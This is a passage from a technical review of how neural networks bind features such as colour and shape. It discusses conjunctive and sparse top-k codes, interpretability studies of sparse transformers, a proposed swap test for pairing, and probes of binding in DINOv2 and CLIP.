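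The earlier calculations on ghosts make this success less surprising. Suppose each of the 300 words activated a random 20 of the 200 units. A list of seven words would activate about half the units, but fewer than one such list in a thousand would produce a ghost. A distributed code of ordinary width can therefore identify the words, if training finds such a code and a way to read it.

Martin also measured networks before training. With large initial weights and the 30-word vocabulary, they averaged 35 to 42 word-selective units by the loose criterion, compared with 40 to 45 after training, so most of their moderate selectivity did not come from the task. However, initial weights alone do not easily explain the 2014 results, because those networks started from the same range of weights at every list length, and only the ones trained on longer lists had many localist units.

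Martin's replication used different software and a different training algorithm because networks with settings close to the original ones failed to learn. Ivan Vankov, one of the original researchers, suggested that the algorithm and the initial weights might explain why the results differed. The original result may well hold under its own settings, but it does not extend to recurrent networks in general. Martin did not repeat the 2015 experiments, which have better controls and remain the stronger evidence that co-activation can favour selective units.

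### One extra unit that separates eighteen scenes

In *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (2001), O'Reilly and Busby explored a compromise between selective and distributed codes. Their conjunctive units are coarse-coded, meaning each responds to several combinations of features instead of one. They illustrated this with a table from earlier work by O'Reilly and Yuko Munakata. In the table, six units each represent a single feature (red, green, blue, square, circle or triangle), and a seventh is active if the scene contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle.

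The table lists all 18 scenes with two objects that differ in both colour and shape. They form nine pairs, and the two scenes in each pair activate the same four feature units. Three of the pairs are:

| Active feature units | Scene with the seventh unit off | Scene with the seventh unit on |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green, square, circle | Red square, green circle | Red circle, green square |
| Red, blue, square, triangle | Red triangle, blue square | Red square, blue triangle |
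| Green, blue, circle, triangle | Green triangle, blue circle | Green circle, blue triangle |

The seventh unit works because it links each of the three colours to a different shape. The two colours in a scene are therefore linked to two of the three shapes, and the scene must contain at least one of those two. One way of pairing the scene's colours with its shapes then includes a linked combination and the other does not, so the unit always distinguishes the two pairings.

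One such unit is not enough for four or more colours and shapes. If yellow and a star are added, and the unit also responds to yellow stars, it still cannot distinguish the two ways of pairing red and green with a triangle and a star. It stays off for both, because neither contains a combination it responds to. Every other choice of combinations for four colours and four shapes also leaves some pairings indistinguishable. The colours and shapes of three objects can be paired in six ways if they all differ, and a single on/off unit can divide these into only two groups. O'Reilly and Busby therefore expect a realistic network to have many partly redundant conjunctive units.

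### A trained network with competition

Mel and Fiser had shown that sets of simple conjunctions can keep binding errors low, but not that a neural network would learn them. O'Reilly and Busby tested whether one would, using scenes of two objects on a four-by-four grid. Each location had eight feature units, and each object activated two of them, which allows 28 different objects.

The network answered questions about each scene. Given a location, it had to output the features of the object there, and given an object, its location. Other questions were about the spatial relation between the two objects, such as whether one was above the other. Correct answers required the hidden layer of 200 units to connect each object's features with its location.

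Training used 26 of the 28 objects. The object in question could appear in 416 combinations of identity and location, each with 150 possibilities for the other object, giving 62,400 possible inputs. After training on 16,000 of them, about a quarter, the network was about 95% correct on familiar objects in new combinations of object and location. After training on about a tenth, it was roughly 80% correct. On the two objects it had never seen, errors levelled off near 15% as the number of training examples increased.

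Many hidden units had learned simple conjunctions of object features, location and relation. Others responded to a location regardless of the object, or to object features regardless of location. Training had therefore produced a mixture of conjunctive and factorised coding, which, according to Johnston and colleagues' analysis, is well suited to combining accurate pairing with generalisation.

The task was easier than the red square problem in two respects. First, each location had its own feature units, so the input already showed which features belonged together, and the network only had to preserve this. Second, the question was present while the network settled on an answer, so the hidden layer may have represented the object asked about more strongly than the other, much as in Rosenblatt's feedback scheme. O'Reilly and Busby doubt that simple conjunctions are enough for the brain, and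 think that it also needs attention to select one object at a time. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, add that conjunctive units take a lot of training to form, and that they depend on the current input and so cannot keep a binding in memory after the objects disappear.

This experiment comes closer than the word-list studies to testing a top-k layer. Its training algorithm, Leabra, uses a *k*-winners-take-all function, in which units compete and only about *k* stay active. O'Reilly and Busby do not state the value of *k*. In a later Leabra model of vision, *k* was roughly 15–25% of a layer, which here would be 30 to 50 of the 200 hidden units.

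Networks trained with Leabra generalised about twice as well as those trained with contrastive Hebbian learning, which O'Reilly and Busby treat as purely error-driven despite its name. O'Reilly (2001) explains in *Generalization in Interactive Networks* that Leabra adds both competition and Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, to error-driven learning. Either addition could have caused the improvement. The comparison did not include a network with Hebbian learning but no competition, which would have helped to separate their effects. O'Reilly and Busby also report only overall error rates, so the improvement may have had little to do with wrong pairings.

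### Items that never appeared together in training

People can imagine an apple beside a car even if they have never seen the two together. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, therefore sets a stricter test, requiring a network to hold any two learned items at once and keep them distinct, even if they never occurred together in training. The word-list networks of Bowers and colleagues and of Martin do not meet this condition because they were trained on lists of several words.

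According to Garagnani, standard feedforward networks fail the test because they are trained with backpropagation, the usual training method, which adjusts every connection in proportion to its share of the error. Every unit then contributes to every item, so the items' patterns overlap, and infinitely many other pairs of patterns could produce the same sum.

Part of this argument is too strong. A network has to distinguish only pairs of items it has learned, not every conceivable pair of patterns, and overlapping patterns can still have a different sum for every such pair. A scene can also be ambiguous when its two items do not overlap, as with the red square and the blue triangle, which have no active unit in common. The claim that backpropagation leaves no unit fully selective is also hard to reconcile with the studies by Bowers and colleagues, whose networks developed localist units under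 a form of backpropagation.

The direct evidence comes from *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, in which Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani trained networks with 20 input, 20 hidden and 20 output units. In two experiments, each network learned two categories, mapping five input patterns to one output pattern for each category. In a third, each network learned to reproduce ten patterns. The networks saw only one pattern at a time during training. The researchers then merged two learned inputs and checked whether the network produced both corresponding outputs. Across 75 trials, no network produced the complete merged output, and average accuracy was 36%.

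The result shows that training on single items does not prepare these small networks for two at once, but not that such networks are unable to represent two items. In the third experiment, each of the ten patterns had a single active unit, so the network could have solved the task perfectly by passing each pattern through its own hidden unit. The 20 hidden units were more than enough for this, but nothing in the training favored that solution. The test also scored only the final output, so the hidden layer may have kept information about both items that the readout had not learned to use. Vanegdom and colleagues inspected the connections of even smaller networks, some with only two units per layer, and attributed the failure to the way backpropagation gives every connection a role.

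Garagnani contrasts these networks with a model of six connected brain areas, each with 625 excitatory cells. The model's local learning rule is Hebbian, but also weakens connections between cells that do not fire together. Connections between areas are sparse, as in the cortex. The model learned 12 items, each presented separately, and formed an assembly of cells for each. No two assemblies shared more than about 5% of their cells, over a wide range of criteria for membership.

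In the demonstration, one assembly was already sustaining its own activity when Garagnani presented the input for a second assembly. Both were then fully active and remained distinct. When the second input ended, its assembly faded while the first stayed active. The example meets the condition that the items had never appeared together, but the model held both only while one was still being presented.

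Nearly separate assemblies avoid ambiguity for the same reason that a local code does, and they have the same limited capacity. If each assembly had 19 cells, like the input patterns, an area of 625 cells could hold only 32 completely separate assemblies. The demonstration also did not test binding between features, because each assembly represented a whole item. A model of this kind would need additional assemblies to represent a familiar colour on an unfamiliar shape.

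### Sparse codes that emerge without a top-k layer

The small model in *Rate Coding Bundle Memory* (2025) divides memory between a pool in which one winner suppresses the rest and a pool in which several memories can be active together, so no single layer has to both select one item and hold several. A separate control system includes a neuron that detects ambiguity.

*Compressed Computation under L<sup>4</sup> Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) shows that a network can learn a sparse combinatorial code without any explicit limit on activity. The network had to apply a simple function to each of many input features, with fewer hidden units than features. An earlier analysis had found that the same task did not lead to computation in superposition under the usual squared error. The 2026 study instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more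 heavily. Doubling an error multiplies this penalty by 16, compared with 4 under squared error.

Under this penalty, training gave each feature its own sparse set of hidden units, and the readout approximately reversed the code to recover the features. When the researchers replaced the learned sets with sets designed by hand, the error measure was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high, which supports their description of how the network works. The features in this task are independent numbers that do not belong to objects, so they can interfere with one another but the network cannot pair them wrongly. The experiment shows that training can find codes like those Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed, but it does not test whether training would also find a way to bind the items they represent.

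## What language models with top-k layers have been shown to do

Language models must learn a much richer code than networks trained on word lists or grids of objects. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of activations, called the hidden state or residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one layer of hidden units, processes each position separately. One research group has put a top-k operation inside the MLP, and another has applied it to the hidden state itself. Both found that individual units became more selective, but neither tested whether the active units can be used to tell which features belong together.

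### Eight active units out of 8,192

For *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each model has five layers and a hidden state of 256 dimensions. Each MLP unit that survives the top-k operation adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. The researchers trained a top-k model for every combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 units per MLP, and four *k* values (8, 16, 32 and 64). They also trained a dense model, without a top-k operation, at each width. They trained all 35 models, 28 top-k and seven dense, on the same text in the same order.

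Most of the analysis concerns a model with 8,192 units per MLP, eight of which are active. The researchers measured how interpretable its units are with an automated score called AutoInterp. GPT-4o-mini reads the passages that activate a unit most strongly and writes a description of the unit. Using only this description, it then predicts which of 20 new passages activate the unit (ten do). The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 100 randomly chosen units. Guessing would give 0.5.

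| Model | Units per MLP | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

The dense model of equal loss predicts the next token about as well as the top-k model, but descriptions of its units led to about 12 correct answers out of 20, compared with 17 for the top-k model. The dense model of equal width did only slightly better than the one of equal loss, so width alone does not explain the difference. The test favoured passages that activate a unit strongly, so the score may miss weaker responses to unrelated things.

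The researchers also inspected 20 random units by hand and found a recognisable concept for each. One unit responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Some units are already conjunctive, such as one that responds to "listen" mainly in phrases like "did not listen" and one that responds to "from" in phrases like "tired from playing". Such units could contribute to binding, but a unit for "did not listen" does not record which character did not listen.

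Such units can also form without top-k layers. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLPs trained on artificial data from 25 clusters developed units that each responded mainly to one cluster.

The limit on activity made the TinyStories models slightly worse at prediction, but extra width made up for it. According to a formula fitted to all 35 models, reducing *k* from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many units to keep the loss constant. However, very wide layers with a small *k* waste some of their units. With 16,384 units and *k* = 8, about 23% almost never became active.

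### Circuits of about a dozen units

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for circuits, small groups of units that together produce a particular prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked the MLP units by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could reproduce it.

The researchers judged each candidate circuit by two ratios. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they set all other MLP units to zero and divided the resulting probability of "eat" by the normal one, which gives a ratio near 1 for a good circuit. To test whether it is necessary, they set only the circuit's units to zero and computed the same ratio, which should then be near 0. A circuit of 11 units scored 0.96 for sufficiency and 0.20 for necessity. Some of its early units respond to the words "for", "something"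 and "to", or to a character's hunger, and later ones promote "eat". When the researchers forced the hunger unit to a strongly negative value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply.

They repeated the search with 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts tested, a circuit of at most 50 units reached 95% of the normal probability, and the median size was 12. Some of these circuits were sufficient but not necessary. For one prompt ending in "mirror", three units reproduced the prediction, but removing them left about 90% of the original probability, so other units must also support the same answer.

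The "eat" circuit doesn't require binding, because Jack is the only character, so the hunger must be his. The prompt "The cat saw a mouse and started to" comes closer to requiring it. The model predicts "chase", which would be a less likely continuation if the mouse had seen the cat, but the researchers did not test the reversed sentence. Their procedure also left attention in place, so a circuit of MLP units may depend on pairings that attention supplies.

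### Compressing the sparse layer

In a further experiment, a smaller network learned to imitate the 8,192-unit MLP in the main model's middle layer, a technique called distillation. The smaller network had only 1,024 units but no limit on how many could be active, and it imitated the MLP closely.

For each teacher unit, the researchers calculated each student unit's average activity when the teacher unit was active, then converted these averages into shares that add up to 1. About 20 student units accounted for 80% of a typical teacher unit's total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher units accounted for 80% of a student unit's total. The two figures are consistent, since the teacher has eight times as many units as the student and 20 × 8 is 160. One student unit, for example, mixed four unrelated teacher units, which responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

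This shows how polysemantic units can arise when a network compresses many sparse features into fewer units. It is a case of feature superposition, and it neither causes nor resolves the superposition catastrophe. If the teacher gives the same output for two different pairings, a student that copies it perfectly will too. Compression might still cause confusion between features, because teacher units that were often active together tended to share more of their student units.

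The same layer also provided a test for sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned vectors. The MLP's output is exactly this kind of sum, since it adds up the vectors of the eight active units. Even so, a sparse autoencoder's closest matches to the units' true vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 means the same direction. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. Later layers of the model also receive the sum rather than a list of the active units, so information that is readable from the units may be harder to recover in those layers.

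### A sparse hidden state and its cost

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied the top-k limit to the hidden state itself. Their models have 8, 16 or 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 or 2,048 units, with 64 active at each position. The last two layers are dense. The researchers introduced the limit gradually over the first 20% of training steps.

The researchers measured selectivity with token entropy. For each unit, they calculated the average response to every token in the vocabulary and converted these averages into shares *p*<sub>d</sub> that add up to 1. The entropy is then

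*H* = −Σ<sub>d</sub> *p*<sub>d</sub> log *p*<sub>d</sub>,

which is low if a unit responds mainly to a few tokens. In the 24-layer models, it was about 6 to 7 with top-k, compared with about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers of the dense model and 8 to 9 near its output. If the logarithm is natural, an entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to an equal response to roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens, and 9.4 to about 12,000 of the 32,000 in the vocabulary. The top-k units are therefore much more selective, but a typical one still responds to many different words. Removing weak activations may also lower the entropy without changing what a unit responds to most strongly.

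A second measure, semantic entropy, was also lower with top-k (3.0 to 3.7, compared with 4.3 to 4.4). Takahashi and colleagues take this as a sign that each unit's preferred tokens have related meanings. However, semantic entropy measures how much the similarities between those tokens vary, so it would also be low if the tokens were all unrelated to about the same degree.

Some units clearly affect the model's output. Increasing the activation of a unit that responds to "work" led the model to write about a power plant and a difficult project. Doing the same to a number unit produced a nearly meaningless string of number words.

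The cost in performance was considerable. These are the results for the largest models, with 24 layers and 2,048 units in the hidden state:

| Measure | Dense | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out training text | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 38.81% | 35.11% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 64.06% | 32.62% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 29.52% | 21.42% |
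| WinoGrande accuracy | 53.20% | 52.33% |
| OpenBookQA accuracy | 25.40% | 27.80% |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 37.49% | 27.90% |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as "just a few points" and conclude that the top-k limit does not materially harm performance. The differences were that small on LAMBADA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell by almost half. Most ARC-Easy questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Even the smallest dense model in the study, with eight layers and 1,024 units, scored 50%.

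Weaker prediction does not fully explain this drop. A dense model with 24 layers and 1,024 units had slightly worse perplexity on held-out training text than the largest top-k model (11.76 versus 11.63), yet it scored 56.27% on ARC-Easy. The study does not identify the cause. The top-k models may fail to bind the parts of a question to one another, but their top-k layers could just as well be discarding factual knowledge.

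Raising *k* closed only part of the gap with the dense model. In an eight-layer model with 1,024 units, perplexity fell from 18.75 with eight active units to 15.81 with 512, compared with 14.67 for the dense model. Something other than the number of active units must therefore contribute to the gap. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 units helped more, lowering perplexity from 16.13 to 10.16 with 64 active units.

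Performance can suffer much less when the limit applies only inside the model's components. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model based on Google's Gemma-2 in which about 8% of the MLP units are active and each token attends to at most 256 others. It nearly matched the original on standard benchmarks. They aimed to save computation, and released models have since used activity limits of this kind. For example, the configuration on the *Gemma3n E4B* page of the Gemma documentation sets activation sparsity to 0.95 in the first ten layers and to zero in the rest.

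### Two circuits in weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most connection weights to zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also use a top-k operation called AbsTopK, which keeps the activations furthest from zero, usually a quarter of those at each location. AbsTopK applies to what the attention and MLP layers read from and write to the hidden state, but does not directly make the hidden state sparse.

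One of the circuits they found comes close to binding. A program sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model later has to predict an operation that suits the variable's type. In the researchers' account, one attention head copies the name "current" to the position of the value. When the name appears again, another head finds that position by the copied name and retrieves the value's type, so the shared position binds the name to the value. Because the task tracks only one variable, it doesn't show whether the model can keep two variables of different types apart.

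Another circuit shows how binding can fail. The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside a nested list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a second head compares the result with a threshold. The average does not record which brackets belong to the current list, so when Gao and colleagues added unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list as if it were nested. The information is lost when attention combines several positions, so the error does not depend on the top-k operation.

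Gao and colleagues found each of these circuits by removing as much of the model as possible while preserving its performance on a narrow task. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the circuits can differ from the model's actual computation.

### Readable units can form ambiguous sets

The four units in the red square example each respond to only one feature. A description of each unit would predict its activity perfectly, so the layer's AutoInterp score would be 1, even though the active units do not show which colour goes with which shape.

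A layer could also give each scene its own arbitrary pattern, which would keep the scenes distinct even though no unit would have a simple description. Martin's LSTM networks did something similar when they stored lists of words without any selective units. A layer's AutoInterp score therefore does not show whether it can bind features.

A small *k* could indirectly encourage binding. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that training an autoencoder to use as few units as possible favors learning one unit for "red triangle" instead of separate units for "red" and "triangle". In a layer with eight active units, this would free one of the eight to represent something else. But a language model is trained to predict text rather than to reconstruct its own activity, so this effect may be weaker.

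Sets of units can also behave differently from what the individual units suggest. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders trained on language models. They added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and compared the active units at the noun's position. If each unit simply represents a property, "yellow shovel" should activate the units for "shovel" and some for "yellow". But adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the units that were active for the noun alone.

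Bolik and colleagues note that a strict top-k layer cannot meet this expectation, because the number of active units is fixed and a new unit can become active only by replacing another. In the main *Sparse Transformer* model, everything the MLP contributes at a noun's position, including information about the noun's adjectives, has to come from eight units per layer.

One response is to interpret whole sets of units rather than single units. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a network that selects very few units from a large pool for each input. On the project page, Schug compares these selections to find earlier inputs that used a similar combination. This method could in principle show that two pairings activate different sets, but similar sets would not prove that the pairings are indistinguishable.

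### Separate positions and a path around the top-k layer

In the red square example, one layer receives the whole scene, but a transformer applies its top-k operation separately at each position. In the phrase "a red square and a blue triangle", the code at "square" can combine "red" with "square", and the code at "triangle" can combine "blue" with "triangle". The two items then have separate codes even if every unit is factorised. Ambiguity can arise only when a single position represents both items.

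The model may often avoid this by retrieving only the relevant item. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that language models track the order of items and use it to find the matching attribute. This order information forms at the items' positions and later moves to the final position. None of this evidence comes from models with top-k layers, but the mechanism depends on attention, which those models also have.

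When one position does hold several items, the result depends on where the top-k operation acts. In *Sparse Transformer*, the MLP adds its output to a dense hidden state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *V* TopK(ReLU(*Uh*)).

Here *U* contains the weights into the MLP's units, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *V* contains the vectors that the units add. Suppose two pairings produce different hidden states, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, but activate the same eight units by the same amounts. The MLP then adds the same vector to both, so

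*h*<sub>1</sub>′ − *h*<sub>2</sub>′ = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>.

The difference between the pairings passes through unchanged, and later layers can still use it. This model can therefore keep the pairing even when the set of active units is ambiguous.

The model in *TopK Language Models* has a sparse hidden state, so a pairing survives within a position only if it changes which 64 units are active or how strongly they respond. The choice of 64 units from 2,048 can carry about 407 bits, and distinguishing two possible pairings takes only one. It is unknown whether training uses any of this capacity for pairings. If it does not, attention could still retrieve the separate codes from earlier positions.

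### A proposed swap test

There appears to be no published test of pairing in a language model with top-k layers. The experiment below is a proposal, and no results for it exist yet. It uses sentences with the same words but different pairings, in the style of the stories that the *Sparse Transformer* models learned from:

| | Hunger mentioned first | Tiredness mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| Jack is hungry, Tom is tired | Jack was hungry and Tom was tired | Tom was tired and Jack was hungry |
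| Tom is hungry, Jack is tired | Tom was hungry and Jack was tired | Jack was tired and Tom was hungry |

Each sentence continues with "so Jack wanted to" or "so Tom wanted to". A model that has kept the pairing should favour "eat" for the hungry character and "sleep" for the tired one. If a model's preference does not change with the pairing, it may be too small for the task, and its internal code would be hard to interpret.

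For models that pass, the next step is to train a decoder, a simple classifier, to identify the pairing from the model's internal activations at the word "so". This word comes after both clauses but before the text shows which character the question concerns. The decoder should be tested on four inputs: the on/off pattern of the top-k units, their exact activations, the MLP's output and the full hidden state. If it succeeds only with the hidden state, the pairing is probably bypassing the top-k layer. If it fails with all four but the model still answers correctly, the model is probably retrieving the pairing from earlier positions when it answers.

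The four sentences include both clause orders so that neither the first name nor the first state predicts the pairing by itself. A linear decoder given only these two facts, as separate features, therefore can't do better than chance, for the same reason that a single threshold unit can't read Thorpe's semi-local code. A nonlinear decoder could combine them. Comparing the two decoders would show whether the layer represents the pairing directly or only the order of the words.

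Huang and colleagues propose a measure that would put the results on a common scale. As in the red square example, the words alone leave one bit of information missing. Subtracting the decoder's average prediction loss, in bits, from one gives a conservative estimate of how much of that information the layer contains.

Decoding can detect information that the model never uses, so the test also needs interventions. For example, "Jack was hungry and Tom was tired" and "Tom was hungry and Jack was tired" mention the two states in the same order. A researcher could copy the activations of the top-k units at "hungry" and "tired" from the second sentence into the first. Because the words at those positions are the same, this should change only the information about who is hungry and who is tired. If the model then completes "so Jack wanted to" with "sleep" instead of "eat", those units carry pairing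 information that affects its answer. If only copying the full hidden state has this effect, the model relies on information outside the top-k units.

Researchers could use the 35 released models to vary *k* and width separately, which would help distinguish the three types of error. If errors come from accidental overlap between patterns, as with ghosts in random codes, they should become rarer as the layer gets wider at a fixed *k*. If they come from omissions, a higher *k* should help. If the code at a position is factorised, the pairing should remain undecodable from the units at any width, according to the proof by Johnston and colleagues, even when every word is easy to decode. The seven dense models would show how much of any failure is due to the limit on activity.

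The comparison uses only one training run for each combination of *k* and width, so small differences could be due to chance. Wider models also predict text better, which could improve their answers without changing how they bind. With checkpoints saved at every 10% of training, researchers could compare models of different widths at equal loss and see whether the ability to keep pairings apart develops along with interpretable units or separately from them.

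The same sentences would be a stricter test of the models in *TopK Language Models*, because their top-k layers leave no dense hidden state that could encode the pairing. The decoder should read the last top-k layer instead of the two dense layers after it, because those layers could use attention to rebuild a pairing that the sparse code at that position had lost.

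## Tests of binding in large vision and language models

Researchers have tested many large models for binding, but nearly all of them lack top-k layers. Their hidden states are dense, so their successes do not show that a layer with only 64 active units could keep the same pairings, and top-k selection cannot have caused their failures. The tests can show whether networks learn to bind through ordinary training, and where they store the pairings. The location matters because a top-k transformer also has separate positions and attention, but its sparse layers might have no equivalent of a dense vector that holds several bound items.

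A correct answer is weak evidence of binding, since a model can sometimes produce the right pairing just because that pairing is common in the world. The strongest evidence comes from interventions on the activations, as in the proposed swap test.

### How much pairing information an image model keeps

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a spatial token, for each one. Many also keep a summary token, a single vector for the whole image. The summary token represents all the objects together, as the single layer does in the red square example, while the spatial tokens largely keep them separate. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of token in DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision transformer.

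If *F* is the feature code of an image, *O* its object code and *Z* the model's representation of it, the binding information in *Z* is

*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*).

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before anyone looks at *Z*, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A second, stricter measure counts only what *Z* adds to the feature code:

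*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*).

The subtraction works because the objects fully determine the features. Dividing the first measure by *H*(*O*), or the second by *H*(*O* | *F*), gives the share of the missing information that the representation supplies.

To estimate *H*(*O* | *Z*), Huang and colleagues train a probe for each possible object. Each probe predicts whether its object is present, given *Z* and the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. The sum of the probes' expected losses is never lower than *H*(*O* | *Z*), so weak probes can only make the estimate of binding information too low. The second measure can be too high, because it also relies on probes for the features, and weak feature probes raise the estimate.

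The main test was hard, with 18 objects in every image. The researchers drew six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared. Knowing which colours and shapes are present supplies only 7.0 of the 39.9 bits needed to specify the objects. The other 32.9 bits specify how the colours and shapes are combined.

| Representation and probe | Binding information | Beyond the features |
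|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token, quadratic probe | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| Spatial tokens, attention probe | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

Unlike a linear probe, the quadratic probe can multiply pairs of activations. A deep network with about 46 times as many parameters recovered only slightly more information, so the summary token probably lacks most of the rest. The attention probe assigns weights to the spatial tokens. When the object in question was present, the probe nearly always gave the most weight to that object's patch.

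The same model therefore keeps almost all the pairings across positions but fewer than half in one vector. The comparison is unequal because the model has many spatial tokens and only one summary token, but it suggests that much of a transformer's ability to bind comes from keeping items in separate tokens.

Huang and colleagues also tested an image vector that joined the summary token to the average of the spatial tokens. As they increased the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each, CLIP kept a smaller share of the binding information, meaning the information beyond the features themselves. This share fell much more slowly than the number of possible scenes grew. With seven colours and seven shapes, raising the input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the share from 47.7% to 56.4%. Binding was harder when objects overlapped, and DINOv2's share fell from 58.7% to 45.0%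 as the camera moved lower and more objects were hidden behind others. On photographs, the models kept between 40% and 47%.

### CLIP keeps pairings that it cannot match

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which compresses a whole scene into one vector. Training makes an image's vector similar to its caption's vector. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on images of two objects, giving it a correct caption for each image and one that swapped the objects' attributes. CLIP preferred the correct caption 56% of the time for simple solids from the CLEVR dataset, and 50% to 51% for two sets of animal images. Guessing would give 50%. On this test, CLIP behaves like a bag of concepts, a list of features that doesn't record which ones belong together.

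Yet linear probes could recover the pairings from each encoder alone. For each object, such as a cube, the researchers trained a classifier to read the object's colour from the vector for the scene, then tested it on combinations of colour and object absent from its training data. On CLEVR, the classifiers were 96% correct with image vectors and 100% correct with text vectors. On the harder animal set, where attributes did not depend on position, they were 95% and 100% correct.

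Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 12%, for eight possible colours. This makes the result look stronger than it is, because a probe could score about 50% using only information about which two colours were in the scene. A better comparison is with encoders they trained from scratch to report the attributes present without pairing them with objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP clearly did better, but a network can evidently preserve a good deal of pairing information without being trained to bind.

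The linear probes succeeded here, but the linear probe on DINOv2's summary token recovered almost nothing beyond the features. The number of objects probably explains much of this difference, since these scenes contained two objects and the DINOv2 scenes contained 18.

If both encoders keep the pairings, their vectors may represent them in incompatible ways. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single linear transformation of the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers. The transformation improved matching on several benchmarks without changing the encoders.

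Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined how CLIP represents the objects in a scene. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contained it at a given place. The sum of two such object vectors closely approximated the vector for the scene with both objects, explaining 92% of the variance in text vectors and 77% to 84% in image vectors, depending on the dataset. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. On CLEVR, the edited vector matched the intended new scene every time.

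Johnston and colleagues proved that such a sum can preserve the pairings only if each object's vector has a conjunctive part, in addition to separate contributions from its colour and shape. In CLIP this part is small. On the animal images, colours and shapes (or their equivalents) alone explained 71% of the variance in image vectors, while whole objects explained 84%. For text, the figures were 84% and 92%. The conjunctive part still encodes the pairing. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the contributions of the separate features from image vectors, a probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for features, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects.

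The conjunctive part does not seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' features, then tested them on scenes made entirely of combinations absent from training. Probes could identify the features from the predicted vectors with more than 80% accuracy once training covered over 30% of the combinations. But for image vectors, accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20%, even with 4,096 hidden units and 90% of the combinations in training. CLIP seems to represent each combination in its own way, as if it had memorised them one by one. The image and text encoders would then have no shared rule for pairing colours with shapes, which could explain why their vectors do not match. Uselis and colleagues present this as a likely cause but did not test it by intervention. They also cite *Does CLIP Bind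 Concepts?* (Lewis and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that CLIP has difficulty recognising objects in novel combinations.

To test whether the problem comes from using one vector per scene, they trained pairs of encoders from scratch. Each encoder was a transformer with about 20 million parameters and a 512-element output. The scenes contained up to two objects and were given as lists of symbols rather than images. Every object in the test scenes was a combination of features that did not appear together in training, and the wrong answers came from swapping features between the two objects.

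These encoders did learn to bind if they had seen enough combinations:

| Possible objects | Share of objects in training needed for high accuracy |
|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% |
| 2,500 or more | about 30% |
| 125,000 | 40% (below chance at 30%) |

A single dense vector can therefore hold two bound objects in a form that extends to new combinations. The symbols made the task easier than real vision, where an encoder must first group the parts of the image that belong together. The experiment also provides little evidence about scenes with 10 or 20 objects.

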